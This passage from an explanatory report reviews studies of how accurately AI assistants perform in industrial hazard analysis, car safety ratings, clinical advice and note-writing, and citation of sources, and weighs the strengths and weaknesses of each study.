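The draft also seems thin. The plant has 14 P&ID sheets, so 72 scenarios is about five per sheet, compared with the 34 that Gemini wrote from one diagram. The agents may have left out the nonsense, or they may have missed many hazards. In the wider design package, reviewer agents running on the same model found that the designing agents had omitted a standard analysis of what would happen if a tube burst in heat exchangers with a large pressure difference between their two sides.

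*Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes software that simulates equipment failures and attaches the results to rows of the HAZOP worksheet. Review by a competent team is still mandatory.

### Rating the danger of a machine

After finding a hazard, engineers have to decide how much protection it calls for. For machinery, the standard ISO 13849-1 turns this into three choices:

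- **Severity:** would the injury be slight (S1) or serious (S2)?
- **Frequency:** is a person exposed seldom or briefly (F1), or often or for long (F2)?
- **Possibility of avoidance:** could the person escape under some conditions (P1) or hardly ever (P2)?

The answers lead to a required performance level from *a* to *e*, which sets how dependable the safety function must be. For a printing press whose rollers can crush a hand, if operators reach in every few minutes and could not pull free, the answers are S2, F2 and P2, and the level is *e*, the highest. If the person assessing the risk decides that operators could pull free, the last answer becomes P1 and the level drops to *d*.

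In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) tested ChatGPT on motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and rotary printing presses. An expert reviewed each answer and sent corrections back to the model. After these rounds, the results fully matched the reference answers for all four machines. Ratings for accuracy, usability and time saving averaged between 4.7 and 4.95 out of 5.

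The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. ChatGPT's result may likewise reflect the expert's guidance, because an expert who keeps correcting a draft until it matches the reference answer will get complete agreement from almost any model. The study is decent evidence that an expert and ChatGPT can produce a correct analysis together, and that doing so feels quick, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT would perform with a reviewer who didn't already know the answer.

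A larger experiment, run without the expert, tested six reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering: Claude Opus, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner. Newer models had replaced all six by December 2026. Each model estimated the required performance level for two sets of hazards, one worded in the style of the standard and the other written by engineers in their own words.

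The difference in phrasing matters because textbook wording often indicates the answer. "Frequent exposure" is F2 almost by definition. An engineer is more likely to write that the operator clears jams several times an hour, and the model has to infer F2 from that. When the prompt contained the standard's rules, accuracy on the textbook hazards was close to perfect and consistent from run to run, and the rules also restored reliable results on the engineers' text. Prompts that asked for free step-by-step reasoning took two to ten times as long and gave more erratic answers, often with too high a level. Adding retrieval to these prompts corrected some answers but introduced errors in others. Only the prompts with rules reliably identified the rare hazards at level *e*.

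That is encouraging, but only for a narrow task. The hard part is judging severity, frequency and avoidance for a real machine. Once someone has chosen those three, the level follows from a table with eight entries, which ordinary software can look up without error.

### Newer models on real car hazards

The car industry makes similar choices under its own standard, ISO 26262. Engineers rate how often a situation occurs, how severe the injuries could be and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. The three ratings determine the hazard's class. The classes range from "quality management" (QM), which means no special safety requirements, through A, B and C to D, the strictest.

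*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) collected 3,000 cases from real car projects, all about a car that accelerates or pulls when it shouldn't. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They gave each model three similar worked examples before it answered, and apparently no search or calculation tools. Some of these models had successors by December, but the test is far more current than the HAZOP and machinery studies that report scores.

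GPT-5.5 classified 41.5% of the cases correctly. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones, was 0.261, the best in the study. A few simple rules based on facts such as speed and visibility, without a language model, scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On the rating for avoiding harm, the rules scored higher than 13 of the 18. Two engineers who reviewed the reference ratings agreed with each other about 90% of the time. Checking existing ratings probably made agreement easier, but the gap between the engineers and GPT-5.5 is still very large.

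Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the dangerous errors more common. Across all nine models, the share of class A, B and C hazards that they wrongly put in QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For class C, the most serious in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, rose from 23.7% to 53.3%, the highest in the study. This is probably because QM is often the correct answer, so a model that chooses it more often gets more cases right while missing more of the hazards that need protection.

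Models also rated some hazards too high. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h while a person crosses the road 33 metres ahead. The experts judged that the driver could usually avoid a collision and put the hazard in class B. The model gave the same ratings for severity and frequency but rated the situation as nearly uncontrollable, which raised the class to D. That error would require extra money and effort, whereas a wrong QM rating could leave a hazard with no safety requirements.

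The scores reported by Wu and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the models are much better at describing hazards than at rating them. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) compared each description with the experts' version on a scale from 0 to 1. With worked examples alone, the models scored 0.96 or more for identifying who was at risk. For the chain of events leading to the accident, the best score was 0.20.

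Some of those low marks may be unfair. In one published example, the model's description omits the downhill road that the experts' description includes, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope either. Other omissions are real errors, such as leaving out a slippery surface, which affects whether the driver can stop. The models can probably name the hazard in most of these cases, since the malfunction is always the same and the prompt states it, but it is harder for them to spot what makes one situation worse than another.

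### Hazards that come from interactions

In a HAZOP, analysts examine deviations one at a time, many of which begin with a broken or stuck component. They use other methods to look for accidents in which every component works. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they check whether each command in a system could be unsafe if it is omitted, given, given at the wrong time or applied for the wrong length of time. For example, an automatic emergency brake could have no faulty parts and still brake too late. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they trace how ordinary variations in linked activities can add up to an accident.

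Early results with these methods were mixed. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied STPA with ChatGPT to emergency braking and to a system that manages electricity demand. They found that ChatGPT could be too unreliable without human intervention, though careful design of the process helped. In another study, cited by Siddique, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 identified.

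In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier outputs. Failing to follow up is a serious fault in STPA because each step builds on the one before. A hazard identified at the start is of little use unless a later step produces a requirement to prevent it. All these models are now several generations old.

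Software can enforce some of this discipline. The tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The model must either fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip one. The same approach would suit a HAZOP, where the tool could list every guide word for every node. But the model still writes the list of controllers and commands. If it leaves out a valve operator, the analysis will look complete even though it omits the operator.

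Assistants also handle combinations of small deviations poorly. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave sensor readings from 60 scenarios to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B, which are all older or small models. When one reading exceeded its safety limit, the models recognised it 97.5% to 100% of the time. When several readings were high together but each was still below its limit, the models gave no precautionary warning. An experienced operator might well worry if temperature, pressure and gas concentration were all rising together. A HAZOP worksheet written one deviation at a time can miss the same pattern, so an assistant trained on such worksheets may not be much help in finding it.

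### What a team gains from an assistant

Human teams miss hazards too. Synergen OG's *AI in HAZOP*, a consultancy article, says that teams often lack a specialist for a critical node and may write "fire/explosion" without working out how the accident would escalate. An assistant can be useful here even if it is sometimes wrong, because it could suggest a hazard that nobody in the room had thought of, and discussing a wrong suggestion takes only a few minutes.

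There is some evidence that assistants can help find hazards. In Iyenghar's study, ChatGPT suggested scenarios and unusual cases that enriched the analysis. Diemert and Weber, whose work Siddique summarises, found useful information in 64% of a language model's responses about hazards. Assistants can also save time on writing. The National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes a US trial in which an AI tool drafted a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis by retrieving information from the project's engineering data. Specialists judged the chapter an acceptable technical first draft, even though the government's cloud service limited the choice of models. However, drafting a chapter from reviewed data is a different task from finding a new hazard. The *Digital Twins* review found that most digital and AI additions to HAZOP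 were still concepts, prototypes or limited pilots.

How much a team gains may depend on when it sees the assistant's work. Siddique argues that a draft narrows the search, because people spend their time checking the hazards listed in it instead of looking for others. Suppose a team working alone would find 80% of a plant's hazards and an assistant would find 50%, and that what one misses has no bearing on what the other misses. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find

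$$1 - (0.2 \times 0.5) = 90\%$$

If the team reads the assistant's draft first, and this cuts the share of hazards it finds itself to 60%, the combined total is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%, no better than the team achieved without the assistant. Siddique therefore favours having people complete their own analysis before they ask the assistant to look for gaps, or having both work independently and merging the results.

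Siddique's argument is plausible, but it rests on a mathematical model, not an experiment, and the size of the effect in a real HAZOP is unknown. The model also assumes that the assistant and the engineers miss hazards independently, which favors the assistant, because an assistant trained on published hazard studies will tend to list hazards that experienced engineers already know. Researchers could test the argument by giving several teams the same plant, showing some of them a current assistant's draft at the start and others only at the end, and counting the real hazards each team finds.

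## What do assistants get wrong in medicine?

Researchers have tested AI assistants more often in medicine than in engineering, on everything from exam questions to visits with patients. The best models answer nearly all exam questions correctly. In advice and clinical notes, their most common serious error is leaving out something important. Several studies found that doctors do better work with an assistant than without one, but there is little evidence yet that their patients end up healthier.

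### Exam questions and doctors' own questions

In June 2026, the journal *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of three general models with two products built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Eric Oermann and colleagues, mainly at NYU Langone Health in New York, began with 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They then used 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores written answers against physicians' criteria, with a panel of three language models doing the marking. Finally, they took 100 questions that doctors had put to the hospital's own GPT service. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reports these results:

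| System | Exam questions (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Dennstädt doesn't specify whether the general models could search the web. Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results, scored 3.27 on the doctors' questions, about the same as the clinical products.

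The general models' lead is less solid than it appears in the table. On the exam, Claude gave 451 correct answers and OpenEvidence 448, a negligible difference. On the doctors' questions, the reviewers' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, although their comments often mentioned safety-relevant omissions by OpenEvidence and Google. UpToDate refused 19% of these questions, and the general models 1–3%. If the reviewers gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini's. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* quotes the researchers as saying that the clinical tools are "likely safe for routine use" but not superior.

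The makers of UpToDate and OpenEvidence both rejected the study. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that UpToDate objected to the small sample, which others could not reproduce, and to the lack of a rigorous reference standard. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, arguing that the general models had seen the published questions and answers in training and that HealthBench rewards style. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had refused the researchers' request for access to its software to build a competing product. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by their results.

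The objection about training data is fair, and the journal's peer reviewers raised it too. But Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence had advertised its own perfect score on the licensing exam a year earlier. The objection also doesn't explain the result on the doctors' questions, which came from the hospital's own records and were added by the team after the reviewers' criticism. Those questions have a different bias, because doctors had chosen to put them to a GPT model.

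Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite using 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. In June 2026, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all of which had access to search or retrieval. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's share of losses exceeded its share of wins by 21.1 points.

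That study has its own weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey, although the researchers have no affiliation with the company and did the analysis themselves. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, only 1.2% completed the evaluation. The median comparison took 127 seconds, including ratings on five dimensions, so physicians must have based many of the accuracy ratings on impressions, without looking anything up.

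Physicians in Feng's study also compared answers to HealthBench questions and again preferred OpenEvidence, by 14.1 points on accuracy. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence had trailed every general model on the same benchmark. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two studies, but the difference in marking probably explains much of the reversal. Language models applied fixed criteria in the *Nature Medicine* study, while physicians compared whole answers in Feng's. A buyer who sees only one ranking could easily choose the wrong product. Neither ranking gives an error rate for doctors' questions, because a physician can prefer the better of two wrong answers.

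### When the facts are incomplete

An exam question usually supplies every fact needed to answer it, but a doctor may start with little more than a symptom. The doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptom (the differential diagnosis) and orders tests to narrow the list. For sudden chest pain, the list should include a heart attack, a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta, because each can kill quickly and needs a different treatment.

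Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on this process during 2025. They used 29 published teaching cases and revealed each one in stages, from symptoms to laboratory results. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, all since replaced by newer versions. The team turned off web search and any optional reasoning setting. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's announcement, reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. (The paper is slightly milder, putting failure rates for differentials at "often exceeding 0.80".)

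The 80% figure sounds worse than it is. A model got credit only if it chose every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right in

$$0.85^{10} \approx 20\%$$

of its attempts, so it fails 80% of the time. Rao's statistical analysis of accuracy on each question puts differentials about 21 percentage points below final diagnoses. That is still a substantial weakness.

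The failure rate doesn't establish Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" while clinicians keep several possibilities open. A model fails equally by omitting a torn aorta, which could kill the patient, or by adding an unlikely condition to a complete list, which might lead to an unnecessary test. The study also had no clinicians for comparison, so it can't show how often doctors would fail under the same rule.

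Test formats can also prevent an assistant from asking for missing facts. Kucharski describes a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, underestimated 52% of emergencies. The researchers required it to choose from fixed options after a single message. OpenAI reran the test with free responses and reported that the model asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently worrying cases. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but a group at Macquarie University also argued that the original figure depended heavily on the format.

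A newer test, *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), covers more recent models. It compared second opinions from eight systems on 300 published cases, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on every component. A model assigned the scores, which rank the systems but don't give an error rate. The test also doesn't show whether the more recent models are better at differential diagnosis when facts are missing.

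### What the advice leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures how much harm an error could do. Its benchmark is built from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. It has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus 1,000 variants with changed details that should not affect the advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm could result from taking or omitting them. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

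The team tested 20 general or medical models and four clinical retrieval tools, mostly in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, following its advice alone could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of the cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. For a simple urinary infection, for example, an answer could correctly recommend a urine test and an antibiotic but fail to list the symptoms that should bring the patient back.

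These percentages are not rates of injury. A language model marked the answers, and it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. A doctor might fill in such a gap without noticing. But the marking model agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another, so its judgements were probably not far off. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than following any system's advice. That comparison may be more relevant for a patient who would otherwise wait months to see a specialist.

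The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, which supports Feng's ranking over the one in *Nature Medicine*. They also handled the altered cases better, although irrelevant changes lowered every model's score. The general models apparently had no search access, so retrieval might explain some of the difference.

### Invented and missing content in clinical notes

Many clinicians use assistants to write up a consultation from a recording. This doesn't take much medical knowledge, but the assistant has to report what people said. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of 25 mock consultations. The researchers used a 2023 version without retrieval and tried 18 set-ups. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's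 diagnosis or treatment.

| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The percentages make the notes look safer than the last row does. A note has about 29 sentences, so even a small rate per sentence means that roughly one note in five contains a major invention, if no note has more than one. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that inventions were more likely to be major (44%, compared with 17% of omissions), but there were so many more omissions that they still accounted for over three times as many major errors.

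Nearly a third of the invented statements were negations (statements that something was absent or had not happened), and most of these contradicted something from the consultation. Invented statements were most common in the plan, the part of the note that sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

In one series of set-ups, better instructions to the model cut major omissions from 61 to none across 25 notes, though the notes still contained two major inventions. But when the team had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major inventions rose to 25, from 4 in a similar set-up without that step. Breaking a task into parts, which seemed promising for HAZOP drafts, can therefore also add errors.

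Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' own notes had an average of one error and four omissions. GPT-4's best set-up had about 0.1 inventions and 2.2 omissions per note, counting minor ones. This comparison favours GPT-4, but the figures come from different studies, and the team measured success on the same 25 consultations it used to develop its instructions for GPT-4. Those instructions started out in the team's own product, so an independent test on new consultations would be more convincing.

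Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes a similar result from a study of 100 hospital stays. Reviewers rated discharge summaries written by a model and by physicians equally good overall. The model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' had just as much invented content. Some of what the physicians seemed to invent may have been true information that they had not recorded elsewhere.

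Error rates vary widely between studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such research, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from Asgari's 1.47% to 61.6%. GPT-4 is several generations old and newer models may well make fewer errors, but a hospital would need to count the errors in its own notes to find out.

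### Replies to patients' messages

An assistant drafting a reply to a patient has to decide both what to say and how to say it. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth studied this in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), using messages from a large rural health system. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, published when the team presented the work in July 2026, describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, but 144,000 of these were training data, and the tests used three sets of 100 to 300 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS answered only the set of 100, which paired partly synthetic messages with summaries of real patient records.

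The team estimated how much of each draft a clinician could keep. Gemini did best of the three, with an estimated 26% reduction in editing. A small model that the team had trained on clinicians' preferences reached 25%. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was also low, at 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians in judgement and style, and a draft can need heavy editing without containing any error.

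The table compares the topics of clinicians' replies with those of replies from three small open models (8 billion parameters), before and after the models were trained on clinicians' preferences.

| Share of replies that | Clinicians | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Ask about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Give a medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
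| Recommend treatment or tests | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Express empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |

Before training, the models usually gave explanations and recommendations when a clinician would have asked a question first. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The draft reply suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the drug, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer checking the draft for false statements could have approved it and missed the possible pregnancy. Training corrected much of this tendency in the small models, so the weakness isn't inherent to language models.

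According to Dartmouth, doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies to patients themselves. The study doesn't show this, because it measured text, not time, and the hospital was not using the drafts to answer patients. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only once doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content, and the best models were far from that level.

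### Doctors working with an assistant

The tests so far have mostly measured what an assistant produces on its own. In a randomised part of the NOHARM study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Their plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI. The difference was larger between physicians who used an assistant and those who did not, but physicians chose whether to use one, and the more diligent ones may have been more willing to try.

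Even with help, the physicians scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant. But the scoring favours long, complete plans, and a busy doctor may reasonably leave out routine advice.

Bokov and colleagues summarise another randomised trial from 2026, in which doctors diagnosed cases better with an assistant than with conventional resources, whether the assistant gave its opinion first or second. This is mildly reassuring about showing people a draft early, which Siddique had warned against for hazard studies, but diagnosis is a narrower task than finding every hazard in a plant. In a separate trial, though, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate.

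### Results from clinics

Written cases leave out waiting-room queues and patients who forget to mention symptoms. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a field study at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda worked with OpenAI on an assistant called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o, an older model. The first version, from February 2024, required clinicians to click a button to get feedback. The version in the study checked the patient's record during the visit and alerted the clinician to possible mistakes.

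The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with those who did not. Independent physicians reviewed records from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. These are relative reductions, so most of the errors remained. The reviewers relied on what clinicians had written, so some of the gain could come from better record-keeping. Still, this is stronger evidence of benefit than any benchmark score, because the clinicians were treating real patients under ordinary time pressure.

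Another Kenyan analysis shows that clinicians don't always use good advice. Kucharski reports that it covered almost 1,500 visits with an assistant whose recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time. The assistant corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. But clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for editing the record, and they were more likely to adopt its harmful recommendations than its beneficial ones. The 99% agreement suggests that harmful recommendations were rare, so this last comparison may rest on few cases, but it would be worrying if a larger study confirmed it.

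It is hard to show that fewer errors make patients healthier, though they should. The Penda study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thinks there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway, which makes it hard to detect whether an assistant changes outcomes. If 4% of patients do not recover, and an assistant prevents one in ten of those cases, the figure falls to 3.6%. A trial would need about 36,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The whole Penda study had fewer than 40,000 visits, so it could easily have missed a benefit or harm of that size.

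## How often do assistants invent sources or misreport real ones?

A citation should let a reader check an assistant's answer. When models cite from memory, many of the works they name do not exist. Assistants that search the web invent far fewer sources, but in tests from 2026 the pages they cited often did not support their claims.

### Four questions to ask of a citation

1. Does the work exist? If not, the citation is fabricated.
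2. Are its details right? A wrong year or journal can send the reader to a different paper.
3. Does it support the claim? If not, the citation is unsupported.
4. Is it the edition in force?

Whether a source is the edition that applies matters more in engineering than in most research. IEC 61511 is the international standard for the automatic systems that shut down a process plant when something goes wrong. The second edition, from 2016, requires an assessment of whether an intruder could tamper with those systems, which the first edition, from 2003, did not. An assistant could cite the 2003 edition correctly and report its design requirements accurately, yet leave out the security assessment. A law or contract may also specify an older edition, so an engineer has to check which edition the plant must follow as well as which is newest.

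*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, argues that a displayed citation often shows only that the source exists, and sometimes does not show even that.

### Citations from memory

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without search tools for references on 101 topics and checked 69,557 citations. Several of the models were small, such as GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the study left out the largest models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. All ten were old by December 2026.

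Software looked up each citation in three databases of scholarly work: Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It then scored the match out of 100:

$$S = 60t + 20a + 20y$$

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles (the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both), *a* is the overlap in authors' surnames and *y* is the agreement on the year. Each runs from 0 to 1. Naser counted a citation as real if it scored at least 80 and as fabricated otherwise.

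By this rule, 41.7% of the citations were fabricated. The rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Structural engineering had the highest rate, at 50.1%, compared with 41.8% for climate science, 39.4% for biomedicine and 26.6% for AI and language processing. Naser suggests that models have learned less about structural engineering because its papers appear mainly in subscription journals and have little presence online. This fits the theory that models err most on facts that are rare in their training text.

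However, the rule counts many real works as fabricated. A real title with the wrong authors and year scores only 60. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 to be real. Accepting every score of 65 or more lowers the overall fabrication rate to 17.4% and the range across models to 9.3–23.8%. More than half of the "fabrications" were therefore probably real works with wrong details.

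The figures also seem inconsistent. Naser reports a fabrication rate of 74.1% when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for seminal work. Both are higher than the overall 41.7%, which would be impossible if those were the only prompts. The overall rate may be lower because, according to the appendix, some prompts had the models pick five papers from a list rather than recall them from memory. Picking from a list should produce almost no fabrications.

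If the 74.1% and 55.0% cover only recall from memory, and the two wordings produced similar numbers of citations, then about 45,000 citations came from memory and 25,000 from the lists. That is roughly seven per response from memory and four per response from a list, close to the eight and five that the prompts requested. Both assumptions are therefore very likely correct, although the paper doesn't confirm them.

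Together, the looser matching rule and the estimate of 45,000 suggest that roughly a quarter of the works cited from memory did not exist. This is a better guide than either 17% or 74%. Too little detail has been published to correct the structural engineering figure in the same way. That figure is decent evidence that models do worse in structural engineering than in the other three fields, but not that they invent half of the works they cite there.

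The ranking of models is also doubtful. GPT-5-mini produced 3,555 citations, about half as many as most of the others. If it picked four or five papers from each of roughly 600 lists, most of its citations came from the lists, and its strict fabrication rate from memory was between 36% and 77%. The effect of wording is better supported, because all ten models fabricated more when asked for recent work.

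Naser also used a control prompt that told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. Naser concludes that models fabricate citations only because users ask for them, but this control can't show what models do when a prompt doesn't mention citations.

### Lookup, agreement and repetition

Naser proposes two ways to filter out invented citations without a database. The first is to check whether different models produce the same title. Of the titles that three or more models produced, 95.6% matched a real work, compared with 16.5% of those that only one model produced. The second is to give a model the same prompt several times and check which citations recur. When a model answered the same prompt three times, 88.9% of the citations that appeared at least twice were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. A well-known paper appears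 many times in the training text, so models tend to repeat it, whereas invented titles tend to vary.

These percentages may overstate how well the filters work. If they include citations from the supplied lists, the models agreed partly because they were choosing from the same papers. The filters also discard real but obscure works, which may be the ones a specialist needs.

Searching a database for the exact title is an easier and more direct way to check a citation. The reader can then compare the authors, year and journal with the record. If the citation has a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), the reader should check that it leads to the same work, because an invented reference can include a real paper's DOI. A failed search doesn't prove fabrication, since scholarly databases cover standards, manuals and company reports poorly. For those, the reader has to ask the publisher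 or find the document itself.

### What remains in published papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Some real references never match a database entry, perhaps because the formatting is garbled or the journal is obscure. The team therefore used the period before 2023, when few authors had language models, as a baseline:

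$$\text{fabricated share} \approx \text{unmatched share now} - \text{unmatched share before 2023}$$

If 1.0% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% are unmatched now, an estimated 0.4% are fabricated. The method can't identify which ones.

By August 2025, the estimated share was 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated citations across the four archives in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the team examined only a 10% sample of papers, so the annual figure depends heavily on scaling up that sample.

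Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. But the increase was larger in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use, so language models are probably the main cause. Most of the increase was in papers with only a few unmatched references among many good ones, which suggests that authors accepted some of an assistant's suggestions without checking them.

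The estimate may also be too low. The team accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, but an invented work can pass that test once other authors have copied the citation. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. A reader checking a citation should therefore find the work itself or its publisher's record, rather than rely on an entry that shows only that somebody cited it.

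Models fabricate perhaps a quarter of the citations they recall, yet fewer than 1% of references in most archives are fabricated. The rates differ because Naser measured what a model produces when asked for references, while Zhao and colleagues examined finished papers, after authors had decided which references to keep. Most references in those papers probably never came from an assistant.

If assistants supply 10% of the references in new papers and fabricate 20% of those, 2% of all references would be fabricated before authors checked them. A measured rate of 0.4% would then mean that authors had removed four in five fabrications. But if assistants supply only 2% of references, the same rate would mean that authors had removed none. Readers can't tell from the audit which case is true, because it has no record of which assistants the authors used, whether those assistants had search, or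 what the authors deleted.

An estimated 78.8% of the fabricated citations in papers submitted to arXiv passed moderation, which does not include a systematic check of reference lists. The team also traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated citations were still there. This figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so peer review may stop more fabricated citations than it suggests. Even so, publication in a journal is weak evidence that anyone has looked up the references.

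### Invented sources in official reports

Government and consultancy reports have had the same problem. A 2025 report by Deloitte's Australian firm for the country's employment department cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report reviewed the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. After an academic at the University of Sydney pointed out errors, Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and refunded part of its fee.

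A US government report on children's health, published in May 2025, also cited studies that did not exist. Some researchers named as authors said they had not written the papers. Officials played down the errors as a formatting problem, and AI's role in them is less clear. In both cases, outsiders found errors that looking up the citations before publication would have caught.

### Fewer inventions with search

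Search should prevent most fabrications, because the assistant can copy a reference from the results instead of recalling it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also gave 1,000 prompts to GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash with search available. The assistants invented only 1–2% of the links they cited.

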